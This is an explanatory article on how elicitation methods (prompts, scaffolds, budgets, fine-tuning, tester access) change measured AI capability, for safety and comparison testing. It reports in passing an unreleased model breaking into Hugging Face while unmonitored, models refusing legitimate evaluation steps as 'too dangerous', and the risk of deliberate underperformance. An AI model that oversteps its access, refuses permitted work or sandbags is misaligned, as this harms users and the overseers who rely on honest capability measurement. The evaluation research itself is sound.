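# How prompting, scaffolding, extra attempts and fine-tuning change measured AI capability

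## What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, grades the results by a fixed rule and reports a score, most often the percentage of tasks solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. Governments and developers also rely on them for safety decisions, such as judging whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack.

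Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. No one tests the weights alone, because someone has to write the instructions (the prompt) and decide whether the model may search the web or run code, how long it may work, and what counts as a right answer. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is an inference about capability and not a direct measurement, since anyone who reads a score as evidence of ability already holds some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

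### One run of an agent

The simplest evaluations grade a single answer to each question. Newer ones often test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. The software that runs a model this way is called a scaffold or harness. It supplies the tools, manages what text the model sees at each step and determines when the run stops.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop used for 40 security exercises. The scaffold sends the model the task prompt, and the model replies with its reasoning and one proposed action, a command for a Linux terminal. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine, adds the output to the agent's memory and calls the model again. The memory held the original prompt and only the last three exchanges, so the agent lost details from early in the run unless the model had repeated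 them since. This limit was a design choice in the scaffold, and it could cause a model to fail a task.

In one of their exercises, the agent must obtain a secret string from a server that requires one-time passwords, and is given copies of the server's files. In a successful run, the model reads the files and finds a username and password in one and a faulty check of the one-time password in another. It then writes a request that exploits the fault. The server returns the secret string, the model submits it, and a program compares it with the answer key, scoring the run 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A run that reaches the maximum number of steps without an answer also scores 0. The complete record of a run is called a trajectory.

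Stopping rules can be more elaborate. For the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI sets a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the limit as 1,000,000 tokens, including both text the model reads and text it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. Each piece of Python code may run for at most 30 seconds.

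The model determines only part of what happens in a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a shared scoring rule. Much of the evidence on elicitation comes from these:

- SWE-bench tests software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and a system must change the code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that engineers screened; SWE-Bench Pro is a later set of longer tasks.
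- Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0, it has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a checking program and a reference solution.
- GAIA tests general assistant work. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that call for browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning, each with one short answer that a program can check.
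- FrontierMath consists of original problems by mathematicians, a typical one needing hours of a specialist's time. Tier 4 is its hardest part.
- Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, assembled 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions across dozens of subjects.
- Capture-the-flag exercises, like those in Cybench, ask the system to find a security weakness and exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag.

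### The same weights, different scores

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to fix 20 small programs with one bug in each. The model's weights never change. At first the prompt is a single line, and the model can read files but not run them. It has 50,000 tokens and one attempt per task. A task counts as solved if every hidden test passes. The model solves 6 of the 20.

The evaluator then reads the 14 failed trajectories. In two of them the model found the right fix but pasted it into its reply instead of saving it to the file. Four fixes contained a slip that running the program once would have exposed. Three runs hit the token limit halfway. In the other five the model misunderstood the bug. The evaluator changes the setup one step at a time, keeping each change:

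| Setup (invented figures) | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Prompt explains how to save the fix | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Model can run the code | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Token budget rises to 200,000 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Three attempts, one success is enough | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| The same three attempts, all must succeed | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The last two rows use the same 60 trajectories and differ only in the scoring rule. The more generous rule estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. On a single task, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts (1 − 0.25³), but a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (0.75³). The order of the changes also matters. If the evaluator had raised the token budget first, the three interrupted runs might still have failed, because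 the model could not yet run the code.

Scores on real tests change in the same way. R&D World (2026) tabulated figures from the developers' own documents for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% and 52.2%. Opus 4.8 leads under either condition, but comparing its score without tools to GPT-5.5's score with tools would put GPT-5.5 ahead.

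On agent tasks, the scaffold can affect the score more than the wording of a question does. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question multiple-choice test, one model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test that small.

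A capability score also depends on the computer the agent runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, scaffold and Terminal-Bench tasks constant and varied only the machine resources, chiefly memory. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but above roughly three times the recommended resources, the agent also began to succeed with resource-heavy approaches, such as installing large software libraries.

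Scoring rules can change how models rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

### Elicitation, uplift and gap

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do on a task after its main training, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computing power or further training. Elicitation uplift is how much a given method raises the measured score for the same model and tasks. In the invented example, letting the model run code gives an uplift of 20 points when added to the prompt already in place.

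The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what a specified actor with specified resources could get from the same model. Suppose the developer had stopped at the second row and published 40%. A software firm that adds code execution and the larger token budget gets 75%, so its gap is 35 points. For a hobbyist who pastes bugs into a chat window, the gap may be zero. For a well-funded group that can train the model further, the gap is unknown until someone tries. A model's elicitation gap is therefore undefined unless the actor and budget are specified. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

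A low score therefore does not prove inability. What an actor can get from a model is its highest score across all the setups the actor could build within a budget. An evaluator has tried only one or a few of those setups, so the best score observed is a lower bound, and the maximum may be far higher. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to developers' own safety tests. An outsider with a better scaffold, more computing power or a different hunch about the model's strengths can exceed the developer's result, so the paper recommends that developers publish capability as a lower bound, with the test conditions attached.

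The argument applies only to actors who could reproduce the evaluator's setup; an expensive scaffold may put the published score above anything an ordinary user will see. It also assumes that a model passes a task by actually solving it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, which means that those tasks were in the models' training data. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of their tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise a score.

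Two lower bounds may also fall short of the models' true capabilities by different amounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports time horizons, which it treats as lower bounds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated and less on the rest. An unknown part of the gap between a well-tuned model's time horizon and a lightly tuned one's therefore comes from the difference in tuning effort.

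### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Elicitation should reveal what a model can already do, but AISI defines it more broadly, as experiments that aim to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. Telling a model where to save its fix doesn't teach it anything about bugs, but a search tool that retrieves a published answer supplies something the model may never have had.

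Many cases fall between these, including the first SWE-bench experiments. The projects were too large for a model to read whole, so a retrieval program chose which files to show it. With keyword retrieval, Claude 2, a leading model of 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues showed it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files, it solved 5.9%. It is equally fair to say that the model was better at repair than its first score suggested, or that the experimenters had done much of the repair themselves by finding the right files.

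METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) call a failure spurious, meaning that it does not reflect the model's underlying ability, if a small amount of training data, a modest change of scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and if the same fix works on practically all other tasks. This definition is workable, though METR presents it as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures really divide this way. Spurious failures are hardest to distinguish from a lack of ability when the model is trained further, because the same examples that uncover a skill can also teach it.

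To measure progress from one model to the next, an evaluator has to distinguish knowledge the model supplied from knowledge a search engine supplied. The distinction is unnecessary when assessing the danger from an attacker who has both.

### Two opposite errors

An evaluator who stops too early can underestimate a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a composite case in which a clinical study tests a small, older model with no tools or extended reasoning and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports this as a finding about AI. In the paper's audit of the research literature, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. AISI cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, a measure called compute-equivalent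 gain.

The opposite error is to credit the model with gains that came from its scaffold. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a then-record 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (23 of 48 problems). Epoch AI ran the test and the developers did not see the problems, so there is little reason to doubt the figure. But the system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or model calls. The score therefore measures the whole system and does not show how the underlying model would compare with rivals under Epoch AI's usual cap.

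Readers of a leaderboard can make the same mistake by crediting the scaffold for a gain when another setting also changed. On GAIA, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4 at 57.6% in one scaffold and 64.8% in another, but the second entry also used the model's "High" setting. Within that second scaffold, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% without the "High" setting and 64.2% with it, so the scaffold may have contributed nothing to Opus 4's gain.

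Tuning a scaffold separately for each model gives a better estimate of what each can do, but makes the models harder to compare. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what is possible at the frontier. The choice of standard scaffold can still favor some models over others. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their basic terminal agent with versions that offered a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

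## Deciding how hard to try, and on whose behalf

How hard an evaluator should push a model depends on what the score is for. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most a hostile user could get out of it, so it runs a ceiling test. The evaluator tailors the prompt, tools and scaffold to the model, keeps every change that raises the score, and stops where the hostile user would run out of money, time or skill. A buyer choosing between two models, or a researcher tracking progress over several years, needs a comparison test. Every model gets the same prompt, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and grading rule, and the evaluator doesn't change the setup even when an obvious fix would help one of them.

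### Why one number cannot serve both

The invented figures below follow two models over two years.

| Invented figures | Fixed setup | Best setup known in 2025 | Best setup known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (released 2025) | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Model B (released 2026) | 50% | – | 70% |

Suppose the developer has decided that any model able to score above 55% needs extra safeguards. Both models score below that on the fixed setup, so the developer would release B without the safeguards, even though a determined user could get 70% from it. A ceiling test would show that B needs them. But ceiling tests are a poor way to track progress from one model to the next. A chart of each new model's best result would rise from 45% to 70%, and a reader would credit B with 25 points of progress when 15 of them came from a better setup that also raises A's score. Model A also crossed 55% during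 2026 with no change to its weights, so its 2025 ceiling test no longer shows that it can go without the safeguards.

A fixed setup also becomes outdated. An evaluator who kept the Cybench agent's memory at three exchanges to keep scores comparable might by now be measuring that limit more than the models. An evaluator who changes the setup has to rerun the older models, because scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

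AISI gets some of the benefit of both kinds of test by standardising the procedure but not the setup. Researchers following its checklist can use their own judgement in writing prompts and building scaffolds, but they have to choose a baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of development, and report both negative and positive results in a shared format. A second team could then repeat the search, even if it ended up with a different scaffold.

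Ceiling tests can also end without a clear answer, so the evaluator needs a rule for that case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It therefore tightened security and paused some internal work without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". A comparison test could have shown that Astra beat its predecessor, but not whether it had reached the threshold.

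Underestimating a model can lead its developer to omit precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

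### Describing the actor

An evaluator told to try "as hard as possible" doesn't know when to stop, because another month of tuning might always improve the result. A ceiling test therefore needs to specify the skill, money, time and access of the actor it represents. An evaluator can imitate "two competent programmers with $20,000 of computing, three months and an ordinary paid account", whereas "a malicious user" is too vague to test.

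Skill consists of getting results out of models and knowing the subject well enough to notice a wrong answer. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework already assume particular kinds of user. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background in creating a known threat. One route to "Critical" is enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. An evaluator who supplies a specialist's corrections during the test will overstate what the novice could do alone. But once somebody posts a good scaffold online, using it takes far less skill than building it did, so it is reasonable to assume that a novice has weak subject knowledge and the best free tools.

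An actor with more money can buy more computing power and hire more staff, which allows longer runs and more attempts. The evaluator must account for both how long the actor can work on the problem and how long after release the evaluation's conclusion must hold. It also matters whether a failed attempt has consequences for the actor. Someone working on a private copy of a program can fail a thousand times unnoticed, while someone probing a live system may get one try before the owner reacts.

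Access comes in roughly four grades:

- **The public interface.** The model refuses some requests, filters block others, and the developer can limit usage or close the account.
- **A version without refusals.** Developers make these for testing and often call them "helpful-only" models.
- **Fine-tuning access.** The actor can train the model further on chosen examples, usually on the developer's own servers.
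- **Full weights.** The actor has a copy and can do anything to it that their hardware allows.

A test of the most a model can do should normally use a version without refusals, even though ordinary users cannot get it. When the public version fails a task, it may have refused rather than lacked the ability. Some users will also get around the refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. A separate test can measure how well the safeguards hold.

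*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a Princeton University study by Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, measured how far an imagined adversary could improve an existing agent on a fixed computing budget, with no outside help. The budget was eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor that costs a few tens of dollars to rent for that long. The adversary could use it for more attempts, longer runs, revised prompts, changes to the agent's workflow or further training. On InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the score rose by more than 40% relative to the starting agent, so an agent that began at 50% would end above 70%.

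InterCode CTF is fairly easy for the field, and spending the same few dollars might achieve much less on a harder test or with a stronger model. The design carries over to other settings better than the figure does. It fixes the attacker's budget, searches for the best way to spend it, and reports the result together with the budget. It also separates targets that the attacker can reset and retry from those that each attempt changes, because the attacker has fewer options against the second kind.

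### When the weights get out

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the limits that an evaluator could otherwise assume. Anyone can train the refusals away and run the model with no filter, monitoring or usage cap, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The evaluator then has to consider the most capable person in the world who might want to misuse the model, working with whatever scaffolds appear over the following years, so the test should include fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework uses this case as its example of matching elicitation to access. Under the same framework, releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning can require a new assessment of a model already in use.

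Some outsiders can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. When customers can fine-tune a model, a test of its maximum capability falls short if the tester only wrote prompts.

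Theft is harder to account for. Someone who steals a model's weights can modify them as freely as someone who downloads published ones, but far fewer people could steal them, and those who could are probably skilled and well funded. Whether to include thieves depends on the developer's security, which a capability evaluator may be unable to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve developers' safety policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) suggest testing a fine-tuned or refusal-free version in case attackers obtain the weights. If a developer skips fine-tuning because its weights are private, its result holds only as long as they stay private.

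### What outside testers can try

Developers increasingly ask outside organisations to test models before release, and those testers can only imitate actors who have the same access to the model as they do. Charnock and colleagues sort the possible kinds of access into levels.

| Access | What the tester can try | What the tester cannot try |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Prompts and scaffolds on the public product, within its usage limits | Anything behind refusals and filters; any test before the public has the model |
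| Black-box | Querying the model before release; versions without refusals or from earlier in training; reading its raw reasoning; switching filters off | Training the model or looking inside it |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; changing how the model picks each token; seeing the probabilities it assigns to tokens; a limited view of its internal activity | Altering the internal activity; training with a custom objective |
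| White-box | Reading and changing internal activity; training with a custom objective; testing the filters on their own | Little, apart from what time and information prevent |

Each row describes the fullest version of its access level, and a tester with black-box access may get only part of that row. A tester who gets all of it can estimate what a skilled user could do after getting past the model's refusals, and can use the raw reasoning to help tell whether the model failed a task or declined it. Sampling answers cannot cover every possible prompt, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the tester tried. Fine-tuning requires at least grey-box access, so a tester with less access who finds no dangerous ability has learned little about what someone who has the weights could do.

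Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. They think developers could provide grey-box access today, and note that OpenAI offered outsiders fine-tuning on their own data as early as 2023. The objection to giving testers more access is that it creates security risks. A tester who sees token probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture, and a record of which training data unlocked a dangerous skill would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers or bringing the testers on site. OpenAI has since started a version of the on-site arrangement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, though their task is to examine alignment, safeguards and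 monitoring rather than to find a capability ceiling.

Time can matter as much as access. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues judge that with three weeks or less, testers usually cannot build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat failed tests, so they find mainly the obvious problems. A team with five working days can do little with permission to fine-tune. Testers also benefit from knowing the system prompt, the developer's own results and the methods behind them. Without that information, they may spend the week rediscovering a fault the developer has already fixed.

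### What the rules ask for

Under OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". In practice, this means using the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI describes the target as the high end of what it expects from people trying to misuse the model. The passage doesn't specify how much money or time the adversary has, so two evaluators could both follow it but put in quite different amounts of effort. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, but still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

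OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion to the Preparedness Framework published in May, explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Both documents treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what could emerge in real use. The newer one also provides for safety margins, such as treating a model as over a threshold when testing cannot rule that out. Its definition of severe harm is much broader, starting from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework. The lower bar for harm probably brings weaker actors into scope.

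Anthropic's policy has changed more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original design, which set capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic substantially updated the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and has sections on published risk reports and their external review. The older policy, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, did describe the people its safeguards had to guard against. It required safeguards strong enough that people with "realistic access levels and resources" would be highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help.

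The passage on theft is the clearest discussion of actors that Stelling and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's framework. The company recommends stronger security for some models because anyone who obtained one could use it to build more powerful models. The passage describes what an actor with the weights might gain, but not how much elicitation a tester should do on that actor's behalf.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues read its appendix on elicitation as an attempt to minimise the risks that testers draw out too little of a model's capability and that a model deliberately underperforms without anyone noticing. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most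 evaluations. Charnock and colleagues take black-box access with basic information to be the minimum and grey-box access to match the current state of the art, but they acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve company frameworks on whether they justify their elicitation as a match for what threat actors could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42 50%, and Amazon 25%. xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was graded. Scores were lower for how the frameworks account for later improvements in scaffolds and fine-tuning. Anthropic and Microsoft led with 50%, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25%. The grades cover written commitments, not what the companies do. Those commitments still carry some legal weight because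 California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

To get full marks on the elicitation criterion, a developer must justify the claim that its tests give an upper bound on what the specified actors could achieve. OpenAI, the top scorer, treats its results as lower bounds. A developer can get from a lower bound to an upper bound only by naming the actor and the budget, searching seriously for the best result that actor could get within that budget, and adding a margin for what the search missed.

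## Fixing prompts, refusals and bugs before trusting a failure

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because a tool was broken, it misread a vague instruction or it declined to try. An evaluator usually has to read the transcript of the run to tell which. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines recommend first improving the setup on a development set of tasks, then measuring the final score on a separate test set.

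1. Run the model on the development set with the best scaffold available. METR's minimum is room to reason, a command line, and some way of managing tasks too long for the model to take in at once.
2. Read the transcripts of the failed runs and record why each one failed.
3. Sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.
4. Repair what a reasonable effort can repair, then run the development set again.
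5. Run the test set, read its failures too, and make only the repairs allowed for each kind of failure.

Keeping the test tasks out of the first four steps guards against a setup that works on those tasks and no others.

### Reading the runs

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on the 40 Cybench exercises ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and it did worse than they expected. The transcripts showed that in several low-scoring runs the model had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so the score alone would have misled readers. Searching the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. To count refusals reliably, a person has to read the transcripts or spot-check the verdicts of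 a second model that reads them.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so Dubois and colleagues suggest mixing random samples with suspicious ones. Runs that hit a token limit or a tool error are good candidates, as are tasks with erratic results and easy tasks that an agent failed while passing harder ones. Very short successes are also worth reading, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Faults in the environment are the first thing to check, because a failure caused by a missing program can easily look like a lack of skill.

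These faults can have large effects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on acceptable numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%. The researchers also re-examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer, and reported that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the rate at which agents passed all five of five attempts by nearly 50%. They were looking for evaluations that had gone wrong, so their examples show how large the errors can get but not how often they occur.

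The grader needs to be checked as carefully as the agent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) traced a spurious 48-point gap in factual-recall scores to a faulty text-matching rule. Comparing the raw responses with their scores revealed the error.

### Spurious failures, tradeoffs and real failures

METR sorts failures into three classes and treats each differently once the test set has run.

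| Class | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let any remaining test failures stand |
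| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it on the development set, then let test failures stand |

A "tradeoff" failure has an easy fix for the tasks being tested, but that fix could do harm on other tasks. For example, an agent told to check its work less will finish more long tasks but miss more mistakes on short ones. The label "real" is slightly misleading because METR also applies it to failures that better tools might fix, if those tools would take a lot of work to design or build.

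Failures caused by bugs are nearly always spurious. Bad habits are harder to classify, and METR offers three signs that a habit is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, a model of GPT-4's level could learn to recognise it, and it consistently errs in the same direction. An agent that always assumes the task must be easy has a spurious habit, but one that overestimates the cost of its plans on some tasks and underestimates it on others has a real weakness. A failure caused by missing knowledge, such as today's date or how the tools work, is spurious if one standard paragraph in every prompt would supply that knowledge, but not if fixing it takes a hint that helps with only one task.

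Refusals count as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them. METR (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for testing, along with a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Testers without such a version can at least grade refusals separately. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI distinguishes the share of all questions a model got right from the share it got right of those it attempted. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The second score may overstate the model's ability if the refused questions were also the hard ones.

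Evaluators may stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure in it. If new types keep appearing as old ones disappear, dealing with the five most important causes is enough. The final report must explain each imperfect test run, and the evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish this work within a month.

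METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. A small amount of work on the scaffold raised the model's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. With newer models too, if a few days of tuning raises the score sharply and leaves many easy fixes undone, another week would probably raise it again.

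### What repairs can do to a score

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 test tasks. The evaluator reads the 60 failures and judges 18 to be spurious, 12 to be tradeoffs and 30 to be real. The score would rise from 40% to 58% if every spurious failure became a pass, and to 70% if every tradeoff did too.

Those figures are upper limits on what the repairs can achieve, because an agent can still fail a task after one obstacle is removed. An agent that refused at the second step never reached the ninth, where it might have made a real mistake. Suppose the evaluator fixes the 18 spurious faults and reruns those tasks, and 11 pass, bringing the score to 51%. Telling the agent to check less then turns 7 of the 12 tradeoff failures into passes, but it also makes the agent careless, so that it fails 3 tasks it used to pass. The score ends at 55%.

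METR's rules would also let the evaluator skip the reruns, count all 18 spurious failures as successes and report 58%. This takes little effort, and for a ceiling test it errs on the side of caution. It works badly for comparing models, because a model that hits more bugs gets credit for more tasks it didn't complete.

Fine-tuning or a better scaffold might turn some of the 30 real failures into passes, so neither 58% nor 70% is a limit on the model itself. Some failures may also be misclassified, which METR acknowledges can push the estimate up or down. If 5 of the 18 failures classed as spurious were really gaps in ability, fixing the other 13 could raise the score to 53% at most.

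Rerunning only the failed tasks biases the score upward, because an agent that passes a task half the time will pass half its reruns by luck, even if nobody fixes anything. A fairer method is to rerun every task the fault could have affected, including those the agent passed.

In a related case, METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified 7 problematic tasks. Excluding them lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased", since reviewing only failed runs can reveal faults that lower a score but not faults that raise it. Excluding the same tasks also lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

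METR's three classes are still informed guesses, with only indirect support since 2024. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, still refers agent evaluators to METR's example protocol, which shows that people use it. Many of the cases gathered by Kirgis and colleagues would fit the spurious class. Neither source tests the central assumption, that a repair which works on one set of tasks will work on practically all others. One useful check, suggested by METR, is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score.

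AISI's checklist leaves more to the researcher's judgment. Besides the baseline, pilot and shared reporting format described earlier, it asks the team to choose its type of analysis in advance and to allow for differences between the development and test tasks. A section on craft covers finding and fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools, and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms its staff are still revising. Its public summary gives no stopping rule like METR's, so two teams could follow the checklist and stop at quite different points.

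### Writing the prompt

Many spurious failures happen because the agent misunderstands its situation. It may wait for approval that nobody will give, leave part of the job for a colleague who doesn't exist, or decide that a difficult task must contain an error. The prompt can prevent some of this by stating the goal, the tools, how to submit an answer and that no human will reply. The scaffold can help too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one that tells the model to proceed on its own judgement whenever it sends a message without a tool call.

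Adding instructions doesn't always help, because an agent may receive instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the developer, and these can conflict. When Gringras passed a restrictive benchmark prompt to a scaffold called the Recursive Language Model, the prompt suppressed the scaffold's functions in all ten cases tried with GPT-5.2. A tester who looked only at the final score might have blamed the model or the scaffold, but the failure came from combining the benchmark's prompt with the scaffold's.

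Worked examples in the prompt show the model what a good answer looks like, but they can also reveal answers to the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an official TAU-bench scaffold included benchmark items among its examples, and excludes that scaffold from its analysis. AISI avoids this problem by taking worked examples from a training set, choosing between techniques on a validation set, and running the final choice on a separate test set. It averages several answers to each question, typically five. It also tunes each model separately, since Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that some models respond particularly well to examples while others are more sensitive to sampling settings.

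With older models, adding "let's think step by step" could markedly improve reasoning. Many current models reason at length without it, so checking that the reasoning setting is on matters more. Better wording sometimes helps very little. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) used an automatic search for better prompts with GPT-4.1 on a two-answer logic task and gained only about 1%. Even with the optimised prompts, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 100% on the simplest to about 52% on the deepest, which is close to guessing. That looks like one of METR's real failures, though a tool or further training might still fix it.

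A model can lose marks for correct work because of the answer format it was asked to use. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on the same questions in five output formats, collecting 140,000 responses. The effect of format varied sharply between models, and much of it depended on whether the grading program could extract an answer. If the format isn't part of the task, the evaluator should fix the extraction or request a simpler format.

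An agent also needs to be told how much of its token budget remains. Without that information, it may submit a hasty answer with most of the budget unused, or still be working when the run ends. METR's scaffold reminds a model to submit when it is nearly out of tokens, and for some models METR saw a small jump in the score at that point.

### Has sensitivity to wording shrunk?

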